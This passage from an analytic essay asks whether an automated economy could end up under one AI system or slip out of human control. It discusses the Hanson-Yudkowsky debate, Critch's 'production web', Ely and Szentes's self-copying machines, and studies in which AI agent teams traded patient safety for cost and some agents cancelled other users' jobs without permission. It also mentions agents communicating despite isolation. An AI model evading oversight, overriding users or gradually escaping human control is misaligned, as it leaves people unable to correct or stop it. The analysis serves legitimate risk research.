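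Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They allow a factor of two for bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, three for running every firm as well as the top firms, and two for moving people into manual work once AI does their office jobs. These multiply to 12, which they round to about 10. The estimate is probably too high, because the factors overlap. Top firms are productive partly because they have good workers and good machines, and better instructions don't give a factory better machines. Twice as many workers also wouldn't produce twice as much if they had to share the same machines.

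For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it. One method estimates how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought prints both figures in billions, but must mean trillions.) If everything they made were new capital, the stock would double in 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1 years. Complex plants can take longer than a year to build, and the calculation ignores the cost of human labour. But Davidson and Hadshar expect the gains from running factories day and night to outweigh the labour costs, and better management by AI to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

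Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts at twice the usual productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would cover a price of $100,000 in five months. But the new robots would soon need new factories, which take a year or two to build. This lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, though using AI for the planning and design that people now do shortens it to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less, with good reason. The robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while labour is scarce, and labour would soon stop being scarce if the number of robots doubled every year.

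Both methods assume that all output goes into making more machines, but a real economy also has to make consumer goods such as shoes and food. Davidson and Hadshar estimate about a year in their main text but "a few years" at the end of an appendix. Even a few years would be short compared with about eight years for industrial robots today.

Growth could then speed up, because producers get better with practice. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the robots. If the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five years and three months, instead of nine years. Doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, judging by fruit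 flies, which can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. These animals have brains and still reproduce that quickly, but the machines would have to make everything else an economy uses as well as more machines.

Fast growth alone does not favour a single owner. If all 100 pump makers doubled in size every year, each would still have 1 per cent of the industry.

### A faster producer among slower ones

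Companies' shares of industry change when they grow at different rates. Suppose one company owns 10 of an economy's 100 general-purpose factories and doubles its capacity every year, while the other owners double theirs every two years. After t years, the company has 10 × 2^t factories and the others together have 90 × 2^(t/2).

| Years | The company's factories | Everyone else's factories | The company's share |
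|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 4 | 160 | 360 | 31% |
| 6.3 | 810 | 810 | 50% |
| 8 | 2,560 | 1,440 | 64% |
| 12.7 | 65,610 | 7,290 | 90% |

The company passes half of the total when 2^(t/2) reaches 9, after about 6.3 years, and 90 per cent when it reaches 81, after about 12.7 years. The other owners keep growing throughout. By then they have 81 times as many factories as they started with, and may think they are doing well.

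To get that far, the company has to keep its lead. If the others learned its methods after three years and then doubled every year too, its share would stop rising at 24 per cent. It also has to reinvest its profits. If the owner withdrew half of them, the company's growth rate would roughly halve and its share would stay at 10 per cent. It also needs enough land, metal, electricity and customers for more than 6,500 times its original capacity. A company that made only pumps would run out of buyers long before then, so it would have to expand into other industries. Finally, it has to go more than 12 years without any government breaking it up or seizing its plants, or any rival state bombing them.

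### One project or the whole economy?

In 2008 Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single project could pull away from everybody else in this way. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops tools that improve one another. It keeps the best tools to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries.

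The closest real example Hanson knew of was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who in 1968 demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few great insights, and that those improvements usually come from a large community of makers and users.

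In a statement quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected AI to make possible a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours rather than years. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky explained that Engelbart's failure proved little because Engelbart still had to buy chips and electricity from other companies, and better software improved neither. A group's improvements build on one another only in the work it does for itself. A factory that could assemble products from atoms, including its own solar cells, would need very little from outside.

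The same reasoning applies to a company that uses robots to build robots. If it makes 25 per cent of each robot by value and halves its own costs, the robots become 12.5 per cent cheaper to build. If it makes 99 per cent of each robot, they become 49.5 per cent cheaper, and it can use the saving to build more of them. When it buys most of the parts, much of the improvement has to come from suppliers, who can also sell the improved parts to its rivals.

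Yudkowsky accepted that self-reproduction is a matter of degree. By the time one country has machines that make 99 per cent of themselves, others may have machines that make 90 per cent, so a rival need not win without warning. But he argued that races become less stable as producers bring more of their supply chains in-house, because a short lead is worth more when growth is faster. The table shows how far ahead a producer would be if a rival followed the same path six months later.

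| Doubling time | Size compared with a rival six months behind |
|---|---|
| Two years | 1.2 times |
| One year | 1.4 times |
| One month | 64 times |
| One week | 67 million times |

The last figure is unrealistic, since a producer would run out of something first. But a lag of several months between robot makers, like that of open-weight AI models behind closed ones, would hardly matter if robots doubled every year and could be decisive if they doubled every month.

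Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underestimating how much producers need each other. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that people imagine the future as a set of self-sufficient tribes, although a worldwide division of labour made them rich. Isolated regions used to grow more slowly than connected ones. A small group may become more capable on its own, but groups that trade improve too and remain far ahead. *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* goes further and describes the whole economy as the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself. The essay proposes a machine that copies itself with the help of bought parts, so its owner would depend on whoever sells them.

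In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson nevertheless accepted that a plant able to copy itself in much less than a year could give its first owner a large and sudden cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on costs just before the breakthrough. How suddenly it arrived would depend on the copying time, the owner's lead and whether anyone had designed products for the plant to make, since even a plant that could make anything would be of little use without good designs.

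In the 2008 debate, Hanson also listed features of an industry that widen or narrow the gaps between competitors, and most of them apply to robot makers. The gaps widen if past success helps a company win again, perhaps because its robots collect more data, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. They narrow if information leaks, if competitors use the same standards or own shares in one another, or if each can serve a different kind of customer. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added how quickly a competitor can use its output to make further progress. This is slow for a pump maker, because pumps do little to help make pumps, but it could be very fast for a maker of robots and AI chips.

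So far, AI itself has developed more as Hanson expected, with several companies close to the lead and others copying them within months. That does not settle the argument about factories, because Yudkowsky's case depends on a producer that has absorbed most of its supply chain, and no company is close to that.

### What holds producers together

Tom Davidson applied the question to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if larger economies grow faster because they can build more robots and do more research, a head start feeds on itself. Davidson uses the formula

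Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting size and k sets the pace. Suppose that two isolated economies start at 60 and 40, and that k makes the larger one grow at 10 per cent a year to begin with. After five years, their sizes are 120 and 60. After nine years, they are 600 and 100, and the larger economy's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. (In the tenth year the formula gives an infinite economy, so it can only describe growth before limits set in.)

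Trade weakens this argument, because economies that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world this way. Davidson thinks the United States might reach half through its lead in AI, and notes that it and its allies together already have more than half.

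Even a bloc that large would depend on specialised inputs from outside. Davidson gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company whose chip-making technology the United States would have to reinvent if the two stopped trading. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of total output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. Specialised inputs therefore give economies a stronger reason to keep trading when growth is slow, because lost output takes longer to recover.

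Davidson finds imitation a stronger objection. A rival can buy a robot and take it apart to copy it, which is easier than inventing one. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German pump maker might use an American AI to learn to build robots in its existing plant, and the next generation of robots would then start out in Germany. The plants would still be German-owned, even though the AI came from American suppliers. Who gained most would depend on competition between those suppliers. A monopolist could charge the pump maker nearly everything the AI was worth to it, but competing suppliers would have to charge less.

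A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that imitation will become harder once AIs do the research, because no human employees will know the secrets and it will be easy to stop the AIs from leaking them. That seems too confident after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents communicated despite efforts to isolate them. Even if the AIs leaked nothing, a customer could still dismantle a robot to copy it. A leader could refuse to sell its robots, but it would lose the income from those sales.

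Shortages of land and energy could slow the leader before they slow its rivals. If a solar panel takes a year to collect as much energy as its manufacture used, a factory that runs only on its own panels can't double in less than a year. New mines and power lines also take time and need permits. The physical limit on energy is much further away. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots, if each used as much energy as a human body. Scarcity might also help the leader, if it is rich enough to buy the best sites first. Davidson adds that a country which temporarily had 90 per cent of world output could make its lead permanent by claiming the resources of the solar system before the others caught up.

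A single company would find it harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, the company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. If it doubled every year, as Forethought estimates for the start of the robot stage, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion in that time. Davidson at first thought monthly doubling was unlikely straight after human-level AI, but later found it more plausible for the much stronger AI that might follow. The company would also have to keep its monopoly and hold off a government with strong military reasons to intervene.

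### Unification without a growth lead

Mergers could turn many competitors into one sooner than growth could. If 100 equal pump makers merged in pairs every year, one company would be left after seven years, even if the industry did not grow. Growth can help finance mergers, since a company that investors expect to double every year can pay for rivals with its own highly valued shares. But regulators can stop mergers more easily than growth, because a merger requires a contract that they can block in advance.

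A government can also take control of what firms produce without buying them. In 1942 the United States halted civilian car production so that the factories could make weapons. The carmakers kept their separate owners and went back to competing after the war. A government could give AI-run factories a single production plan overnight. Returning to competition might be harder, though, if the owners had closed their own planning departments in the meantime.

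In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill raise the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI but still win the industrial one. It might do this by investing more. Suppose an economy that reinvested all its output would double in a year, and two countries that start at equal size reinvest 60 and 30 per cent of theirs. After ten years, the first has doubled six times and the second three times, so the first has 89 per cent of their combined output. A state that can hold down consumption and overrule objections to new factories may find it easier to reach 60 per cent.

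This advantage would not be automatic. The Soviet Union invested heavily and still fell behind when technology changed. A state that overrules objections will also build factories nobody needs. Democracies can invest more when they feel threatened, as they do in wartime. China's industrial robots belong to many firms, so a Chinese lead in robots would not by itself put industry under one system.

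Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is how long economies have typically taken to double. To have such a lead, the larger economy would need to have grown by inventing things its rival could not copy. Size alone is not enough, since American output is about eight times British output, which is three doublings, and Britain is not 90 years behind.

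### Agreements between copies

A coalition that outgrows everyone else may have trouble staying together. Davidson points out that if 51 of 100 equal powers combine to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Powers that foresee this might refuse to join, unless AI lets them make promises they cannot break.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how such promises might work. The paper concerns emulations, which are computer programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do the same work. A "superorganism" is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. It could save a worker's state at its most alert, run a new copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards, which a worker that cared about its own survival would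 resist.

Shulman expected this to give superorganisms a decisive advantage in an unregulated market. Suppose an ordinary emulation does $100 of work a day on a computer, and a member of a superorganism does $120 on the same computer. As copies multiply, they bid up the computer's rent. Once the rent passes $100 a day, the ordinary emulation can no longer afford to run. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them.

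Companies already start fresh copies of AI agents for each job and then discard them, although today's agents are not emulations. This makes Shulman's mechanism more realistic, but it also removes much of the advantage for any one group, because every factory that rents a model can copy and discard agents in the same way.

The paper's discussion of treaties is more relevant to separately owned factories. Two states that distrust each other could set up an inspection team with copies loyal to each side. Every member would see the same evidence and could raise the alarm, but could send only short, public messages. Afterwards the team would return to its saved state, so it could not retain any secrets. Pump makers could use the same method to enforce a common production plan. Inspectors would check each factory's output without revealing its designs to competitors. The industry would then have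 an orchestrating system despite its 100 owners. Competition law would normally treat this as a cartel.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that common values are hard to maintain in large groups. Teams and firms often achieve them, but nations mostly do not. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and returning them all to one saved state erases what they learned. Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits with less effort. An emulation could agree to the terms of its life, including when it would end, before anyone created it. Hanson concluded that groups with common values might, at most, become somewhat larger than they are now.

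The objection is stronger against one giant group of copies than against a treaty, because inspectors need to agree only on what counts as a violation and lose little by forgetting what they saw. But the parties to the treaty would need to know that nobody had tampered with the inspectors, which is difficult if the inspectors all run on computers owned by one party or by the company that supplied the model.

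## Could people lose control of an automated economy that nobody runs?

Suppose no pump maker outgrows the others and no treaty unites them. The industry keeps its 100 owners, and each owner has an AI that directs one factory. Some researchers think people could still lose control of such an economy, because competition might push every owner to hand more decisions to AI than any of them wanted to. The danger would come from the goals these systems ended up serving, and nobody would have the power to change the whole economy's course.

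### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described this possibility in the 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch calls the result a "production web", and it develops roughly as follows:

1. Competing technology companies sell software that studies a firm's accounts, work and messages and recommends better decisions. Managers find that it can manage their staff directly and even settle quarrels.
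2. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives. Firms that automate less fall behind.
3. Highly automated firms strike deals faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Suppliers of materials, builders, power companies and robot-run factories come to form a network that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
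4. Oversight fails. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Competition law doesn't help, because it looks for harm to consumers and goods have never been cheaper.
5. People eventually realise that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

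No AI in this story plans to seize power, and the early steps make most people richer. In another of Critch's versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but the firms move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and the stricter ones either relax their rules or lose influence. The fastest version takes about two years and ends with factories that each take six hours to build and then produce five more a day. At that rate, one factory would become 10 million in nine days. Forethought expected early robot factories to take about a year to double, so this version is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

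The first step has begun, as many smaller European companies already use software that helps manage staff, though most say that people still make the decisions. One reader of Critch's essay objected that it assumes much of the economy will always adopt the most efficient method. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers can turn against a company that automates too much. These are good reasons to expect the process to be slow and uneven, but they would prevent it only if the slower firms could survive indefinitely.

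### Why stopping one firm would not stop it

Critch calls the production web a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it recovers when somebody interferes with one part of it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much who performs each step. Suppose a regulator closes one of 100 pump factories because its AI has been cutting corners. The other 99 need to make only about 1 per cent more pumps each to fill the gap. The most automated ones can probably do so soonest, so the closure would reward the firms most like the one that was closed.

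A firm that slows down to let people check its decisions loses orders to faster competitors and shrinks, so the industry soon returns to its former speed. Even an owner who understands the danger may therefore see no point in slowing down alone.

Critch thinks that two kinds of remedy are probably both necessary. Developers could give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and governments and firms could reduce the pressure to compete and find better ways to cooperate. Processes that don't depend on any single participant can also be useful. Critch approves of a proposal to have regulators compete to find the best ways of controlling AI, a system that would keep working even if any one regulator failed.

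### A company with no people in it

Scott Alexander imagined a similar economy in 2016, in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother at the end of the chain wants to drive her child to football. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software, and every change raises profits. Once an automated investment fund has bought the shares and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, the company is as busy as before but no longer does anything for anybody.

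Alexander was not sure that an economy could reach this point. In theory, a company that makes mining robots from steel could trade forever with one that uses those robots to produce steel. But the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and the profits eventually go to human shareholders. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop of companies that serves no one, so it would have to form by accident.

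Such accidents might come from small errors that add up. Suppose there are 100 layers of companies between a mine and the people it serves, and each layer passes on 99 per cent of what the previous one wanted. Only about 37 per cent of what those people wanted would reach the mine. Alexander also mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. A human customer can see that this price is absurd, but an automated purchasing system might not.

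*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why people might be unable to correct such a drift. Economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A pump maker that needs welders has to pay them enough to stay, and a government that depends on their taxes has some reason to listen to them. If AI does the work, people lose this leverage, even if no AI ever seeks power. The losses can also reinforce each other, for instance when automated companies spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules. People who own shares or can vote would still have some influence without a job, so the outcome depends on how well those rights hold up once nobody needs their work.

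### If every AI is loyal, where does the harm come from?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised the main objection to the production web in the discussion beneath Critch's essay. He argued that if a pump company's AI wanted what its shareholders wanted, it would still automate the factory, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as any of them, but it would use the proceeds as the shareholders wished. If drinking water ran short, it would work as hard to secure water for them as to secure steel for the factory. If competition was leading to disaster, it would explain this to the board. Christiano asked Critch to name the decision by which an aligned AI would harm its owners. In Critch's story, the companies' real goals are opaque and left over from training, and Christiano thought this misalignment was what made the companies dangerous.

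Critch believed that companies which care only about growth would outcompete those that also care about people. Christiano accepted that firms which reinvest more grow faster, but thought the effect would be very slow, because a rich economy can look after people with a small part of its output. Suppose that most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the generous owner will still have grown about 6,900-fold, though it will have lost nearly a third of its share. Christiano's rough estimate of the lost share was a half.

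Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can gradually reduce it. In his scenario, a company's AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to decide more on its own. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. All the other boards do the same, though each wishes the others would stop. Even if each decision has a 99.99 per cent chance of being acceptable to the board, the chance that 10,000 in a row are all acceptable is only about 37 per cent.

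Christiano answered that an AI that keeps the board happy day to day while moving away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. Another participant suggested that the answer depends on how much work it takes to correct the AI. If a small team could correct it in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned, and the real problem is that competition leaves no time for a short pause. If correcting it takes nearly as much work as training it did, Christiano's description fits better.

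The argument is easier to judge if we assume every AI is perfectly loyal. Suppose each of the 100 pump makers can save $1 million a year by dropping human checks on how its AI disposes of waste. Each owner who does so pollutes water that all 100 use, causing $50,000 of damage to every owner, including themselves, or $5 million in total. The table shows one owner's yearly gain or loss.

| The owner's choice | The other 99 keep their checks | The other 99 drop their checks |
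|---|---|---|
| Keep the checks | $0 | −$4.95 million |
| Drop the checks | +$0.95 million | −$4 million |

An owner gains $950,000 by dropping the checks, whatever the other owners do, so a loyal AI that considers only its own factory will recommend dropping them. If all 100 owners follow this advice, each loses $4 million a year. This answers Christiano's question, because every AI serves its own shareholders and the harm comes from what each company does to the others.

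But a loyal AI could also see that the owners need an agreement. Even if only 21 of them agreed to keep the checks and the other 79 kept polluting, those 21 would each lose $3.95 million instead of $4 million. Each member could still gain $950,000 by breaking the agreement, so somebody has to enforce it.

Carl Shulman, also in the discussion, thought that governments could. The United States, its allies and China produce a large share of the world's output, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much less than the threat of human extinction. Shulman expected AI advisers loyal to these countries' leaders to warn them of the threat, and expected governments to react as they have to the danger of nuclear war rather than as they have to climate change. Critch thought that the more automated companies and countries might gain ground in steps too small to make leaders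 act together, while everyone else copied them to keep up. In 2021, Critch's personal guess was that such a race had a 10 per cent or greater chance of ending in human extinction this century, and that the chance of a takeover by a single system was about 3 per cent at most.

Shulman's argument is convincing for a danger that leaders can see coming, but less so for slow damage. If automated firms took 1 per cent of the remaining farmland every year, half the farmland would be gone in about 70 years, but no single year's loss would look like an emergency.

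Owners might also deliberately choose an AI that doesn't share their preferences. Hadfield and Koh point out that people often bargain better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are, and that it is easier to choose an AI's preferences than a person's. Suppose two pump makers could save money by ordering steel together, and each tells its agent to insist on at least 60 per cent of the saving. The agents can't reach a deal, although both owners would have accepted half. Hadfield and Koh warn that choosing agents this way could become a race to the bottom, and better alignment would not prevent it, because the agents are doing what their owners chose.

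### Machines that make only machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, built a mathematical model of an economy in which firms want only profit and people end up with nothing to consume. Machines use electricity to make two things, consumer goods and more machines. Firms choose how much electricity each machine gets, but its software determines what it makes. The software also copies itself onto every new machine. A machine of type h makes h copies of itself and turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. If it produces f(e) from e units of electricity, consumers get

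f(e) − h.

Each machine wears out after one round, so an economy of machines with h = 1 keeps a steady number of them. If such a machine produces 3 units in all, it replaces itself and leaves 2 units for consumers. If a copying error then creates a machine with h = 1.01, that machine makes almost as many consumer goods, 1.99 units, but its descendants multiply by 1 per cent a round. If they start as one machine in a million, they will be as numerous as the ordinary kind after about 1,400 rounds. Later errors can push h higher, until the machines make only more machines and no consumer goods.

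If buyers understand each machine's software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much. Firms then give less electricity to those machines, and those machines die out. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the fast copiers sell for the same price and get the same electricity as the rest, so they take over.

Ely and Szentes also studied the case in between, where buyers can measure how many copies a machine has made, but only with some error. They proved that with any error, however small, the only stable economy is one in which people consume nothing.

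The proof works because a small enough fault is very hard to detect. Suppose the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. An ordinary machine then never measures above 1.1, and buyers destroy every copy made by any machine that measures higher. A faulty machine spreads if it still leaves more than one copy on average. The table compares two kinds of measurement error.

| Copies the machine makes | Chance of detection if large errors are rare | Average copies left | Chance of detection if all errors are equally likely | Average copies left |
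|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 | 5% | 0.96 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 | 10% | 0.92 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 | 25% | 0.79 |

In the second and third columns, errors become steadily rarer towards the limit of 0.1. Buyers catch the machines that make 1.02 or 1.05 copies often enough to stop them, but miss enough of those that make 1.01 copies for them to multiply. In the last two columns, every error up to the limit is equally likely, and even the smallest fault in the table dies out. The proof relies on errors becoming rarer towards the limit. Ely and Szentes assume that the likelihood of an error changes smoothly, so it falls to zero there.

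The proof also doesn't show how long the economy takes to reach its final state. In the table, the machine that makes 1.01 copies gains about 0.5 per cent a round, so its kind would double in about 140 rounds. If errors could not exceed 0.001, the most successful faulty machine would gain only about one part in two million a round. Doubling would then take 1.4 million rounds, so the fault would hardly matter if each round took a year.

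It also matters that the model has no government, that nobody in it can wipe a machine and install clean software, and that people keep supplying all their electricity even when its price falls to zero. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests dropping the assumption that output grows in proportion to inputs, since rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep copying themselves. It also suggests allowing more kinds of contract between people and machines.

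Buyers also judge each machine by one measurement. If records showed which machines ran the same software, buyers could average the measurements of 1,000 copies, and a 1 per cent excess would almost certainly show up. Ely and Szentes therefore give a good reason not to rely on prices alone to remove small faults, but people would have many other ways to look for them.

### Do well-behaved agents make well-behaved groups?

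Critch and Christiano disagree, in part, about whether a group of individually aligned AIs would be aligned as a whole. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 tasks and found that teams of AI agents behaved less ethically than single agents.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason. In one test, AI agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, which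 would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. Since no program could meet both goals, the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested five of Anthropic's Claude models. In some runs one agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. They typically ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12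 to 17.

The teams did worse on sepsis mainly because each agent stuck to its own part of the job. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did notice. The single agent did 24 points better than the team on average across the models, and these three differences accounted for 84 per cent of that gap. The same differences explained the news results less well.

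The most reliable remedy was to make one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to the situation of separate firms, because their agents worked for different users. They created 77 scenarios in which users had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs one agent served everybody, and in others each user had their own agent and the agents could usually message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5. For the computing budget and the software queue, the percentages are the share of the best possible value that the agents achieved.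 For the clinic, they show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced got a new one.

| What the users shared | One agent for everybody | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for 4 or 8 users, but not for 16 |
| Queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

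Larger groups often failed because most of the agents did nothing. When the number of users sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. By contrast, some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

The best remedy varied. Groups sharing the computing budget did better with a lead agent that told the others what to prioritise, and the clinic's agents needed clearer instructions. When users shared a food order or a holiday booking, letting only a lead agent complete the purchase made little difference. Blocking payment until the paying agent had read its messages worked much better. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with this block, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent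 of those they reran unchanged.

These findings apply best inside a firm, because the agents in *Aligning AI Teams* had a common goal and in effect one employer. They do not show how competing firms would behave. They do weaken Christiano's objection a little, since the same model chose more safely alone than in a team, even though the team had no competitors and no conflict of interest. A pump company's AI systems could each pass their tests separately and still ship a dangerous pump because none of them ran the company.

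The agents in *Worse Together* had different users but no money. In a market, the users could have bid for computing time, and prices would have shown which jobs mattered most. The experiment is a better guide to how AI agents would share things that have no price, such as a river, than to how they would behave in a market. In both experiments, the successful remedies depended on somebody who could instruct every agent or change the rules for all of them. Nobody can do that for rival pump makers unless a government intervenes.

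### What could keep people in control?

The registration rule that Hadfield and Koh discuss would help preserve the paper trail, since regulators could trace every AI agent that makes contracts to a person or firm. If the register also recorded which model each agent ran, regulators could pool their measurements and look for small faults that no single buyer would notice. But registration doesn't make anything illegal, so regulators might learn which 100 agents bought up a valley's water and find that every purchase was lawful. Agents registered in another country, or to a company with no assets, would also be hard to hold to account.

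Liability would make owners pay for damage to other people. In the waste example, an owner who drops the checks gains $950,000 and does $4.95 million of damage to the other 99. With liability, that owner would lose money on average even if only one claim in five succeeded. But the others would have to show whose waste caused the damage, which is difficult when 100 factories use the same river. A small company also couldn't pay for a disaster, and a large enough disaster might leave no courts to order payment. Compulsory insurance would cover some of the damage that a small company couldn't pay for, though no insurer could cover the collapse of a country's food supply. It would also give insurers a reason to inspect the company's AI before anything went wrong.

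Shared limits on competition deal more directly with the problem that an owner who stops alone loses orders. A government could require every pump maker to keep its human checks, so that no owner lost orders by keeping them. Owners who arranged this among themselves might break competition law, which is one reason Critch expects boards to fail to agree. The rule should cover only the checks, because letting owners agree on prices as well would create a cartel and raise prices for customers. A country that adopted the rule alone would face the problem in Critch's story, where firms move abroad. It could reduce this problem by taxing imports. If the checks added $2 to the cost of a pump, a $2 tax on imported pumps made without them would remove foreign makers' advantage in the home market, but not in export markets.

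A government could also limit the damage without knowing an AI's goals. Critch's story ends with a shortage of farmland, water and oxygen, all of which people can measure. A cap on how much water a factory may take from a river would apply equally whether the factory was run by a misaligned AI, a loyal one or a careless human. Such caps would not cover harms that nobody had thought to measure, and they would work only if companies had not already captured the government.

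Human ownership is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A law could require every company to ultimately have human owners, which would rule out the company Alexander describes that belongs only to software. But the companies in the production web scenario have human boards, and those boards lose control because they can't follow what their companies do. Owners would also need powers they can use in practice, such as replacing the AI, receiving accounts that an independent person can check, and taking profits out of the business.

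The power to shut machines down has a similar weakness. Firms in Ely and Szentes's model can cut off any machine's electricity and still lose everything, because they don't know which machines to switch off. In the production web, the problem is that people can't manage without the machines they would need to switch off. A shutdown order would also have to cover the whole industry. A threat to shut down the factories is credible only if people can live without them for a while, which requires stocks of food and spare parts and some workers who still know how to run a waterworks by hand. A government could test this by stopping a tenth of the pump factories for a day each year, starting while it can still easily turn them back on.

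## What would a single orchestrating system put at risk, and what might it prevent?

If one AI directed all 100 pump factories, it could restore human safety checks at every one on the same day, so no factory would lose orders to a rival that had dropped the checks. It could also do great harm if it pursued goals of its own, if the people who command it used it against everyone else, or if it made a mistake when nobody else was left to make pumps.

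How much harm the system could do depends on what else it runs. An AI that runs only pump factories has to buy steel and electricity from people who can refuse to sell. The table covers a system that has spread well beyond one industry through growth, mergers or a government order.

| What the system controls | If it pursues goals of its own | If its commanders misuse it | If it makes a mistake |
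|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | It can keep its computers running and cut off people who try to stop it | They can black out a city that resists | Every region can lose power at once |
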